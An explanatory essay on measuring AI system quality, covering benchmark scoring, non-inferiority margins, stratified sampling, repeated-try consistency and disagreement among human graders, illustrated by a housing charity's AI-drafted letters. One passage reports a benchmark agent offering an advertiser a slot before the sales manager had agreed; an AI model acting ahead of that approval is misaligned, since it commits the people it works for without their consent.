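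FrontierCode also tries to avoid rejecting valid alternatives. A language model can adapt the tests to the function names a change uses. The working fixes that failed in SWE-bench Verified because of a name could have passed this way. The developer also has to write a correct solution quite unlike the reference, and if that solution fails, the criteria are too rigid.

The current version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has more blockers per task and larger changes. At its launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.1%.

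The 49.1% is an average score. A change that breaks any blocker gets zero, while one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets, which may be less than 100%. At least 49.1% of the attempts must therefore have passed every blocker. If those attempts earned 80% of the points on average, about 61% passed. Both percentages are based on criteria written beforehand, so neither can be read as the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Maintainers looked at each change and decided whether to merge it for METR, but not here.

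The charity needs to know whether a draft is usable, and a recipient's acceptance measures that more directly than a win rate does. But a recipient's judgment is only as reliable as their knowledge, so the charity should ask its caseworkers rather than its tenants.

### Whose work, and is it good enough?

"As good as a person" can be a high or a low standard depending on the person. GDPval sets a high one. It selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks, and the expert who did the work had also written the request, so they knew exactly what it meant. A model could lose to such an expert and still do as well as an ordinary competent worker.

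Human work can also be worse than users need. FrontierCode starts from changes that real projects have merged, but the reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of version 2.0's tasks. Cognition explains that reviewers often found subtle edge cases in the originals. In one merged change, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project. A system that matched that change would have repeated the vulnerability.

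One argument for the human standard is that users would still face human mistakes without the AI system. If a tenant would otherwise get a caseworker's letter, an equally good one from the system leaves her no worse off. This is a good reason not to demand more of a machine than of the people it would replace, but it assumes that both make mistakes in the same pattern. If one caseworker misunderstands a rule, only her tenants suffer, whereas a system may repeat the misunderstanding in every letter on the subject. Matching human work also does little for users if the existing service is already failing them.

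To measure its caseworkers fairly, the charity needs to take replies from all of them, including new staff, without picking out the best. It has to grade the replies before a colleague corrects them, and give the AI system the same tenant message and guidance that the caseworker had. Rare mistakes are especially hard to measure: if the charity found 3 serious errors in 300 replies, it would estimate a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. The 1% limit on serious errors is therefore a reasonable target based on human work, but it only roughly reflects how often caseworkers make them.

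### No worse, within a margin

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new treatment is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the usual one. The new treatment can be worth using even if it cures slightly fewer patients. No trial can show that two treatments are exactly equal, because every trial leaves some uncertainty, so the researchers run a non-inferiority trial instead. Before seeing any results, they choose the largest shortfall in the cure rate they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference in cure rates. The new treatment is non-inferior if the largest shortfall in that interval is smaller than the margin.

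The charity could use the same method to compare its drafts with caseworkers' replies. If *a* is the share of AI drafts that pass the rubric, *h* is the share of human replies that pass, and graders read *n* of each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(*a* − *h*) ± 1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *h*(1 − *h*)/*n*]

Suppose the charity chooses a margin of 5 percentage points. An unusable draft takes a caseworker 12 minutes longer to handle than a usable one, so 5 more unusable drafts in every 100 would add an average of 36 seconds per reply, which the charity can accept. Before paying for a trial, it works out what trials of different sizes would show if 88% of the drafts and 90% of the caseworkers' replies passed.

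| Letters of each kind | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −14.3 to +10.3 | Undecided |
| 300 | −7.0 to +3.0 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | −4.7 to +0.7 | Non-inferior |
| 5,000 | −3.2 to −0.8 | Non-inferior, though slightly worse |

The drafts are 2 points worse in every row. With 50 letters of each kind, a careless writer could report "no significant difference" between the AI system and people, though the drafts might be 14 points worse. With 5,000, the drafts are clearly worse than the replies, but by an amount the charity has already decided it can accept.

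The charity has to choose the margin before the trial. Otherwise, after seeing results from 300 letters of each kind, somebody could easily decide that a shortfall of 8 points was acceptable. The charity also needs a separate margin for serious errors, because if caseworkers make them in 1% of replies, a margin of 5 points would allow them in 6% of AI drafts. The same method works for win rates. Counting ties as half a win, the charity could set 45% as the lowest acceptable win rate against its caseworkers and require the whole interval to be above that.

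Careless grading makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If graders passed letters by tossing a coin, about half of the drafts and half of the replies would pass, and a large enough trial would find the drafts non-inferior. GDPval's graders were far better than chance, but disagreement among them still pulls win rates towards 50%, which makes a model that is worse than the professionals look better than it is. The charity can guard against this by adding letters with known faults and checking that the graders fail them.

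Repeated comparisons can also lower the standard. If the charity compared each new version of its system only with the previous one, and allowed a shortfall of up to 5 points each time, its score could fall by almost 15 points over three updates. The charity should compare every version with the same human standard.

### One attempt, or a whole exchange

At work, people usually ask what the client meant, show a first version and correct it. GDPval leaves out these steps. Its requests include the full context, which helps the models, because finding out what the client wants is often part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

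A single-attempt test can overrate a model on vague requests, but because it leaves out revision, it can also underrate the model on work where someone will give it feedback. METR's agents had only one attempt, so METR doesn't conclude from the rejections that they couldn't produce acceptable work. It suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished change.

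The charity can keep its comparison fair by giving the caseworker and the AI system only the tenant's first message. A reply that asks for the date on her notice is then equally good whether the caseworker or the AI wrote it. To find out whether tenants end up with the right advice, the charity would have to follow each exchange until the question was settled and record the caseworker's time.

### The charity's choice

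A full non-inferiority trial would require caseworkers to grade about 2,000 letters, half of them written by people. The charity can't spare that much time, and even a good result would only show that the drafts were about as good as the human-written replies. It therefore keeps its original standard of 85% usable drafts and at most 1% with a serious error.

The charity can still use METR's check. Before finalizing the rubric, it can mix a few dozen caseworkers' replies, unlabelled, into the first batch of AI drafts. If graders fail a third of the caseworkers' replies, which the charity considered good enough to send to tenants, either the rubric is stricter than tenants need or the service has been worse than anyone thought.

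## Choosing test cases and repeating them

The charity's 85% target applies to all the drafts its system will write, but caseworkers can grade only a sample. The test messages therefore have to resemble the ones tenants will send, both in wording and in how often each kind of message appears.

### Real, handwritten and generated requests

The simplest way to get such messages is to draw them at random from the charity's inbox, after removing names and addresses. The draw has to be random because a caseworker who tries to pick typical messages tends to pick memorable ones.

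Teams that have no real requests yet often ask a language model to write some, but these can differ from real requests in length and topic. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages of a Warsaw university faculty. A Google tool generated 1,851 questions from those pages, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' averaged 6.8. A typical student question was "Timetable?" Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but only 8% of the generated ones.

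The chatbot first searches for the page that answers a question. On the generated questions, the right page was among the top five results 82 to 90% of the time, depending on the search method. On the students' questions, it was there only 53 to 55% of the time. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have done just as well. Only three of the 165 students' questions separated the best search method from the worst, so Kucia and Gawlik's claim that the ranking of the methods reversed is too strong. But the slowest method, which did best on the generated questions, gave no benefit on the students' questions.

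Those 165 were the only student questions that the researchers could match to a page. The other 49% were too vague, or depended on live information or the student's own circumstances. Every generated question had an answer, because the tool wrote it from a page that contained one. A generated test set of this kind can show whether a system finds its way around all the guidance, but not whether it asks for a missing date. (The students' questions are only a substitute for real use too, since people may write less in a survey than to a chatbot.)

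Some benchmarks also use a model to play the user. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

People can write cases that a random sample would rarely contain, such as a message from a tenant who has found the locks changed and has a child inside. If the draft is bad, the charity has found a fault but doesn't know how often tenants will meet it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) tests AI answers about the news using real prompts left almost unedited, expert-written scenarios that seldom arise naturally, and generated prompts that fill gaps and provide matched versions for controlled comparisons. The charity could generate two copies of a message, one with the date of the landlord's notice and one without, to see whether the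 system responds differently.

The charity has an inbox, so it measures its pass rate on real messages and keeps a separate file of written and generated messages for finding faults. A team with no users yet can ask prospective users what they would type. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 of these questions before launch.

### Sampling by group

About 5% of the charity's messages concern eviction deadlines, where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home. A random sample of 200 messages would contain about ten of these. If six of the ten drafts passed, the 95% confidence interval for that group's pass rate would run from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be much use.

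The charity therefore sorts its messages into two groups and picks test cases at random from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. It makes messages about eviction deadlines a quarter of the test. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Share of requests | Messages in the test | Drafts that pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction deadlines | 5% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everything else | 95% | 150 | 135 | 90% |

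Altogether 165 of the 200 drafts pass, or 82.5%, which looks like a failure to reach 85%. But the test contains five times as many eviction deadlines as the inbox does. To estimate the overall pass rate, the charity has to weight each group by its share of requests:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%

The unweighted figure can also make a system look better than it is. If 98% of the eviction drafts passed and 82% of the others did, the unweighted pass rate would be 86%, but the weighted rate would be 82.8%. The rate of serious errors should be weighted too. If two of the 50 eviction drafts had serious errors and none of the others did, the unweighted rate would be 1%, but the weighted rate would be 0.2%.

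The weighted figure of 88.5% doesn't show that two in five drafts about eviction deadlines are unusable, so the charity also reports that group separately. With 50 messages, the interval for the group's share of usable drafts narrows to between 46% and 72%, but the overall figure becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of about 4.6 percentage points either way instead of 4.4 for a plain random sample.

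The weights are estimates too. The charity gets its 5% by sorting a random batch of past messages. If the true share were 10%, the overall figure would be 87%, so a moderate error in the share has little effect on it.

Reweighting can also correct an accidental imbalance. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes rewriting test questions in different people's styles. Dropping the rewrites that changed a question's meaning could leave too many easy questions, so the researchers weighted the results to restore the original mix of difficulty. Weighting can't help with a kind of request that is missing from the test.

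### Between requests and between tries

The system may write a good draft for a message today and a bad one for the same message tomorrow. A pass rate of 90% could mean that every request succeeds 90% of the time, or that 90% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail.

| | Every request succeeds nine times in ten | Nine requests in ten always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One try passes | 90% | 90% |
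| All eight tries pass | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight tries passes | Almost 100% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, which assumes that the tries are independent. If they are, a caseworker who spots a bad draft can ask for another, which will probably be fine. If instead the same requests always fail, a second draft is a waste of time, but the charity may be able to find out which requests those are and have caseworkers answer them.

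*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure in the middle row, pass^k, which is the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark tests agents on customer service for a shop and an airline. An older measure from programming, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which makes sense when a program can test several attempts and keep one that works. Pass^k suits customer service better, because another attempt doesn't help a customer whose refund has already gone to the wrong account.

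If an evaluator runs a task *n* times and *c* of the tries succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all of them:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

With four successes in five tries and *k* = 3, this gives 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, but that method overestimates on average.

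A low pass^k can result from erratic performance or from consistent failure on some requests. A system that always succeeds on 43% of requests and always fails on the rest would have the same pass^k, 43%, as the erratic one in the table. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, therefore also reports the share of cases on which every try gives the same verdict, right or wrong.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) uses the symbol differently, for the chance that an agent succeeds on *k* different examples of one type of task, such as ten separate catalogue requests. This is closer to what a manager wants to know before leaving an agent unsupervised, but it mixes variation between requests with variation between tries at the same request.

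For outputs that are scored rather than passed or failed, HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, uses the worst result of *k* tries. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), a model answers each of 60 cases ten times. The evaluator draws *k* of the ten scores at random and keeps the lowest, then averages these lowest scores. If three drafts of one letter scored 10, 9 and 4, the average would be 7.7 and the worst of three would be 4. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the worst of *k* is 1 only when all *k* tries pass.

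Grading mistakes multiply over tries just as they do over criteria, so even a perfect system can look inconsistent.

### How consistent agents are now

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Two models differed greatly despite having almost the same average.

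| | One try passes | All 20 tries pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks, but on only about 21% of its tries at the rest. Kimi-K3 succeeded every time on far fewer tasks, but on about 48% of its tries at the others. A company that could restrict an agent to tasks it handles well would much prefer GPT-6 Astra, but the choice would be less clear for a company that could check each result and try again.

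*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated office workdays. The best agent, based on Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of the tasks on a single try. Among tasks with three graded tries, it passed 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% all three times. In one task, the agent played a television programming director who had to move a local show. It did everything right on one try, but on the other two it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. Correcting the mistake later didn't count, because the advertiser had already read the offer.

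Consistency seems to improve more slowly than average performance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. Accuracy rose a good deal, but the overall reliability score, which includes consistency and resistance to rewording, rose only a little. The paper points out that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. The charity's system is an assistant, because a caseworker reads every draft.

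*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that scores still vary between runs when the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, is turned down to zero. The study ran coding agents ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero also cut one agent's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so an evaluator using that setting would have been testing a worse system than the one people use.

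### New cases or more tries?

If caseworkers have time to grade 200 drafts, the charity could use 200 messages once each or 50 messages four times each. The uncertainty in the pass rate depends on how much requests differ from one another (*b*) and how much tries at the same request differ (*w*). With *N* requests and *R* tries at each, the variance of the measured pass rate is

(*b* + *w*/*R*) ÷ *N*

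Adding requests reduces both terms, but repeating the same requests reduces only the second. Suppose the true pass rate is 90%. If every request has a 90% chance of success, *b* is zero and both plans give a margin of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. If 90% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, *w* is zero, and 50 requests give a margin of about plus or minus 8 points, however many times the charity repeats them. So for a fixed number of graded drafts, repeating requests never makes the estimate of the overall pass rate more precise and may make it much less precise.

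*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five tries at each. On average, a model passed all five tries or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Repetition would probably help more with a model like Kimi-K3, whose results vary so much on the same task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result for a multiple-choice test. With a fixed budget, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spreading the calls over more questions and then more wordings.

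More tries make sense when new cases are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of tries is

√[(*w* ÷ *b*) × (cost of a new case ÷ cost of another try)]

In their data, *w* ÷ *b* was about 0.28, so five tries per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as another try. CoworkerBench's most promising tasks went through at least two weeks of revision, so running each one three times is reasonable. The charity gets new messages for free and pays mainly for grading, so it should use each message once.

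The charity still needs to repeat some messages to learn which kind of inconsistency it has, because a single try at each message can't separate *b* from *w*. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three tries were enough for a rough estimate. The charity could run a few dozen of its messages three times each, perhaps mostly the ones about eviction deadlines, and keep the extra drafts out of the main pass rate.

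### Related cases

A set of 200 drafts is less informative if many of them concern the same thing. A tenant may send five messages about one notice, and a system that misreads the notice will probably get all five wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is an early statement of this problem for language models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller allowed for the similarity of answers about the same passage, the standard error of the score was about three times what the usual formula gave. The test was therefore as informative as one with roughly 1,000 unrelated questions.

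If cases come in clusters of equal size *m*, and the results within a cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cases are worth about

*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

unrelated ones. Suppose the charity had a model reword 20 real messages in ten ways each, and the correlation was 0.5. Its 200 cases would be worth about 36.

Repeated tries at the same request also form a cluster. When Zhou and colleagues treated their 495 results per model as unrelated, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Averaging the tries at each request first, then calculating the interval from those averages, corrects this. For larger clusters, Miller gives a formula, and software such as *evalci* (2026) does the calculation. The charity can mostly avoid the problem by drawing no more than one message from each tenant.

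### Test sets that have gone bad

Messages that developers have used to improve the system can't count towards its pass rate, just as the first batch of drafts can't. Gerlach warns against "teaching to the test", in which scores on a narrow set of cases rise but real quality doesn't. The charity needs one set of messages for development and another that developers don't see, with each tenant's messages kept in a single set. Goldfarb and colleagues fix the core of their test set before each run and keep the prompts secret so that AI companies can't tune their models to them. They aim to keep about 65% of the set from one round to the next so that results stay comparable, and to replace the rest.

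CoworkerBench includes only tasks that at least one of four models failed during development. Selecting for difficulty in this way makes the benchmark better at exposing weaknesses, but its 50.0% result isn't an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at ordinary work. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may also favour models that weren't among the four.

The charity could make this mistake by testing a new version only on messages the old one had failed on. If every message has a nine in ten chance of a good draft, about 18 of 20 failed messages will pass the next time even if nobody has changed anything. The team would wrongly think it had fixed the problem. It should run both versions on the same fresh messages.

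A model may also have seen the test cases in its training data, perhaps with good answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the newest problems they could find, though they concede that a model could still have seen them. Tenants' private messages are less likely to have been in the training data than the sample questions on the charity's website. But if the charity has given the system old messages and caseworkers' replies to learn from, it has to leave those out of the test. The surest way is to use only messages that arrived after the system was finished.

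## When human graders disagree

The charity now has test messages and a draft reply to each. Two people who carefully apply the rubric to the same draft will sometimes mark it differently. The charity can't calculate a pass rate until it decides whose marks count and what to do when they conflict.

### Who should grade

A tenant is the best judge of whether a letter is clear to her and whether it frightens her, but she can't tell when a deadline is wrong. A caseworker can spot the wrong deadline, but because she reads housing guidance all day, a sentence that seems plain to her may baffle someone who has never heard of a tribunal. After some training, people with no housing experience can check that a letter fits on one side of paper and that its sums are right, though they can't tell which missing fact would change the advice.

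In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on how people label and score data for AI systems, and interviewed ten researchers who had done such work. All ten had struggled to choose graders. Harvey and colleagues treat the wrong choice as a fault in itself, because a careful grader can still be the wrong one to ask. For example, an AI model's ratings are no use in a study of what people prefer.

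Expert graders can also disagree. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) notes that experts who had developed a scheme for judging arguments reached only low to moderate agreement when they applied it.

The charity has caseworkers grade the drafts, because judging the four criteria every draft must meet takes knowledge of housing. It also shows a few dozen drafts to tenants and asks what they would do next. If tenants misunderstand letters that caseworkers passed as clear, the caseworkers are grading clarity too generously, even if they agree with one another.

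### Why careful people give different marks

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them overlooked something. A tired caseworker, for example, might miss a deadline that the AI made up, but would correct her mark as soon as a colleague pointed it out. Feedback and a second reader both help.

Other disagreements come from the instructions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of people labelling each name in a text as a place or an organisation. If a sentence begins "Berlin decided", even careful labellers can't know how to label a city that stands for a government until someone adds a rule. The charity's caseworkers could likewise disagree about whether a link to a general page on rent is "relevant" to a question about a rent increase.

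Graders sometimes disagree because they lack information. They can't tell whether a message containing a reclaimed slur is hateful unless they know who wrote it. If a tenant attached a photograph of her landlord's notice and the test file has lost it, two caseworkers may guess differently about what the notice said. The charity should restore the photograph or remove the case from the test. But if the tenant never gave the date, the draft should ask for it, and the graders have everything they need to judge the draft.

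Some graders disagree because they want different things from a letter. Suppose a draft warns that a tenant who misses the deadline "may have to leave your home". One caseworker finds this honest and another finds it cruel, though both have read the whole letter and understood the criterion. A trainer could teach them to mark alike, but only by choosing one view for both. That may be worth doing, as long as the charity realises that it is setting a policy rather than correcting a mistake.

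To find out whether two caseworkers disagree because they mark inconsistently or because they hold different views, the charity can give each of them the same draft again a few weeks later. If either changes her mark, at least part of the disagreement was inconsistency. If both stick to their marks, they probably mean them. Researchers hardly ever run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which 56 reported one.

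Asking graders to explain their answers also helps. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their disagreements. They had originally chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted the other reading as valid.

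Misjudging why graders disagree can be unfair to them as well as useless. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting graders' work and refusing to pay for it, although disagreement on that scale suggests that the instructions or the data are at fault.

### Disagreement among physicians

The largest body of evidence on expert graders comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians, each mark recording whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

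Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, so they were not the main reason for the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers would have cut the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Replacing graders would therefore have hardly reduced disagreement.

Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations according to whether they contained uncertainty, and of what kind.

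| Conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

The middle row is surprising because I would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer. Perhaps they could still agree on whether an answer admitted the uncertainty. The table gives the charity a reason to check that graders see the full message and the right guidance before it blames their judgement.

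These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, however, and most of the rest remains unexplained. No physician marked the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure how consistent each physician was. The inconsistency may be large. In a study they cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies reached the same diagnosis as before only 53% of the time.

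The results don't carry over to every task. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of offensive language found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of drafts to which two graders give the same mark. Its weakness is that graders who mark at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

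kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but their marks were otherwise unrelated. Suppose two caseworkers grade 100 drafts from an early version of the system, half of them poor, and later grade 100 drafts from a much better version.

| | Early version | Better version |
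|---|---|---|
| Both pass the draft | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first caseworker passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second caseworker passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both fail the draft | 45 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

With the early version, each caseworker passes half the drafts. By chance they would both pass 25% and both fail 25%, so the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.80. With the better version, each passes 95%. By chance they would both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95) and both fail 0.25%, so the expected agreement is 90.5%. The observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower, so kappa is slightly below zero.

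This happens in published work too. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models for analysing satellite data and other maps. On two attributes they agreed about 13 and 14 of 14 models, yet the reported kappa was 0.00 for both. (For the attribute with complete agreement, the formula actually gives 0 ÷ 0, which has no value.)

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Kilem Gwet thinks kappa exaggerates chance agreement because it treats every mark as if the grader had assigned it at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this with the view of Kraemer and colleagues, who point out that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things it measures are nearly all alike. Their point fits the second column of the table. The caseworkers each failed five drafts, but never the same one,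 so their 90% agreement is no evidence that they can recognise a bad draft. The result doesn't show that they were careless either, since there may have been hardly any bad drafts to find.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, would give 0.89 for the better version. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), citing other statisticians, explains that switching to AC1 changes the model of chance rather than repairing kappa. An evaluator who wants a high number could pick whichever coefficient gives one, so printing the four counts is more honest. The charity can also measure agreement on its first batch, which has many faults, so a low kappa there would be harder to excuse.

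Cohen's kappa also requires the same two people to grade every draft. Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when different people grade different drafts but every draft gets the same number of marks, and Krippendorff's alpha when some marks are missing.

### What "substantial agreement" is worth

People often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. The kappa of 0.64 for the two people who scored EverydayBench outputs is "substantial" on this scale but only "moderate" on McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes.

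According to that comment, McHugh worries that "substantial" is the wrong word for 61% agreement in a clinical laboratory. But if each grader passes half the items, a kappa of 0.61 means they agree on about 80% of them, not 61%. The worry is still reasonable, because a laboratory might find one disputed result in five intolerable.

The labels are the same whatever the marks are for. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* advises against them partly for this reason, and adds that they don't reflect the uncertainty of the estimate and that people apply them to statistics they weren't designed for. Caban thinks the scale has no special authority in AI evaluation and proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.80 for decisions about deployment. Tying the minimum to the stakes is an improvement, but the values are still round numbers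 that somebody chose.

The charity learns more by asking how the disagreement would affect its decision. If one caseworker would pass 91% of the draft letters and another 79%, whether the system meets the target depends on who grades them. If both would pass 88% but disagree about a few borderline letters, the pass rate is stable, though the charity can't be sure which letters are bad.

High agreement also doesn't show that the marks are right. Two caseworkers who both rely on last year's guidance will have a high kappa even if they pass the same wrong deadline every time.

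### When more than one mark is reasonable

Two graders may give different marks, but a single grader may also think that either mark would be fair. If the form offers only "pass" and "fail", she has to choose, and her choice then looks like a firm opinion.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this situation rating indeterminacy. They compare two ways of asking graders for a rating. In forced choice, the grader picks one option. In the other, she marks every option she considers reasonable, and those options make up her "response set".

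Their model of how a rating arises has three steps. A grader first has a stable response set, the options she would consistently endorse if she took care. A slip may then add or remove an option. Finally, if the form demands a single answer, she picks one from the set that is left. In symbols, if θ lists the shares of graders who hold each stable response set, and O lists the shares of forced choices, then

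O = F(Eθ)

where E contains the probabilities of slips and F the probabilities of choosing each option from each set.

Suppose the charity asked a large number of caseworkers whether one draft is clear enough, and none of them answered by mistake. Of these, 60% consider only a pass reasonable, 10% only a fail, and 30% either. If everyone has to choose one answer and the last group chooses a pass four times in five, 84% of the answers will be passes (60% + 24%). If that group chooses a pass only one time in five, 66% will be passes (60% + 6%), even though nobody's opinion of the draft has changed.

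An evaluator can't work backward from forced choices to graders' opinions without knowing how undecided graders choose, because many different sets of opinions produce the same choices. A result of 84% passes, for example, could also come from a group with no undecided caseworkers, in which 84% accept only a pass and 16% accept only a fail.

Guerdan and colleagues focus mainly on how this affects the choice of a judge model. Evaluators usually combine people's forced choices into one "correct" label per item and prefer the judge model that matches these labels most often. A model that shares people's opinions but fails a draft when in doubt will look worse than it is. Another model may match the labels only because its opinions and habits both differ from people's in ways that cancel out.

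They tested this on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a summary is fluent or a comment toxic, with nine commercial models as candidates. They selected a judge by the usual measures of agreement, then saw how well it did two jobs: deciding which outputs to block, and estimating what share of outputs has some property. The judges chosen in the usual way performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. (An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34%, from five models rating toxicity.)

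The 31% is the worst result, not a typical one. In a draft covering eight models, Guerdan and colleagues describe a task on which choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the best available judge for estimating a share. On the fluency task, choosing by another measure gave GPT-3.5 Turbo when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

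A more basic limit of the experiments is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose the unfavourable option would also have accepted the favourable one. They tried a range of values taken from the models' own behaviour. The mechanism is convincing, but the experiments don't show how often human graders are undecided. The researchers' model of grading also assumes that all graders make mistakes and settle their doubts in the same way, which real graders may not.

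Guerdan and colleagues recommend writing the task so that graders know what to do when unsure, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that is impossible, they recommend asking graders for every rating they consider reasonable. In their experiments, asking for both a single rating and all reasonable ratings on just 100 items worked almost as well as having full response sets.

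For clarity and tone, the charity's form lets caseworkers grade a letter "pass", "fail" or "either would be reasonable". The charity needs the third option mostly for these qualities, because a sum or a deadline is either right or wrong. A caseworker who chooses it would be comfortable sending the letter, so the charity counts it as acceptance.

### Four ways to settle a split

Even after the charity corrects careless marking errors and clarifies the criteria, some caseworkers will pass drafts that others fail. How it should handle these drafts depends partly on whether it thinks they have a right mark.

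A majority vote makes most sense when there is a right answer. Suppose three caseworkers at a charity each mark a draft correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be right 89.6% of the time. That gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. And if one caseworker finds a draft honest and another finds it cruel, a vote only shows which view is more common in the office.

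Graders who discuss their marks also assume that there is a right mark, or at least one that everyone could accept after hearing the reasons. One caseworker may have noticed something that the others missed. If she can show that the 28-day rule is not in the guidance, her mark should stand, even if two colleagues who let the rule through would outvote her. The *ToxiREX* annotators' corrections show how much of an apparent dispute such a review can clear up. But people may agree with whoever is most senior or most stubborn, so graders should mark alone first, and the charity should keep those original marks.

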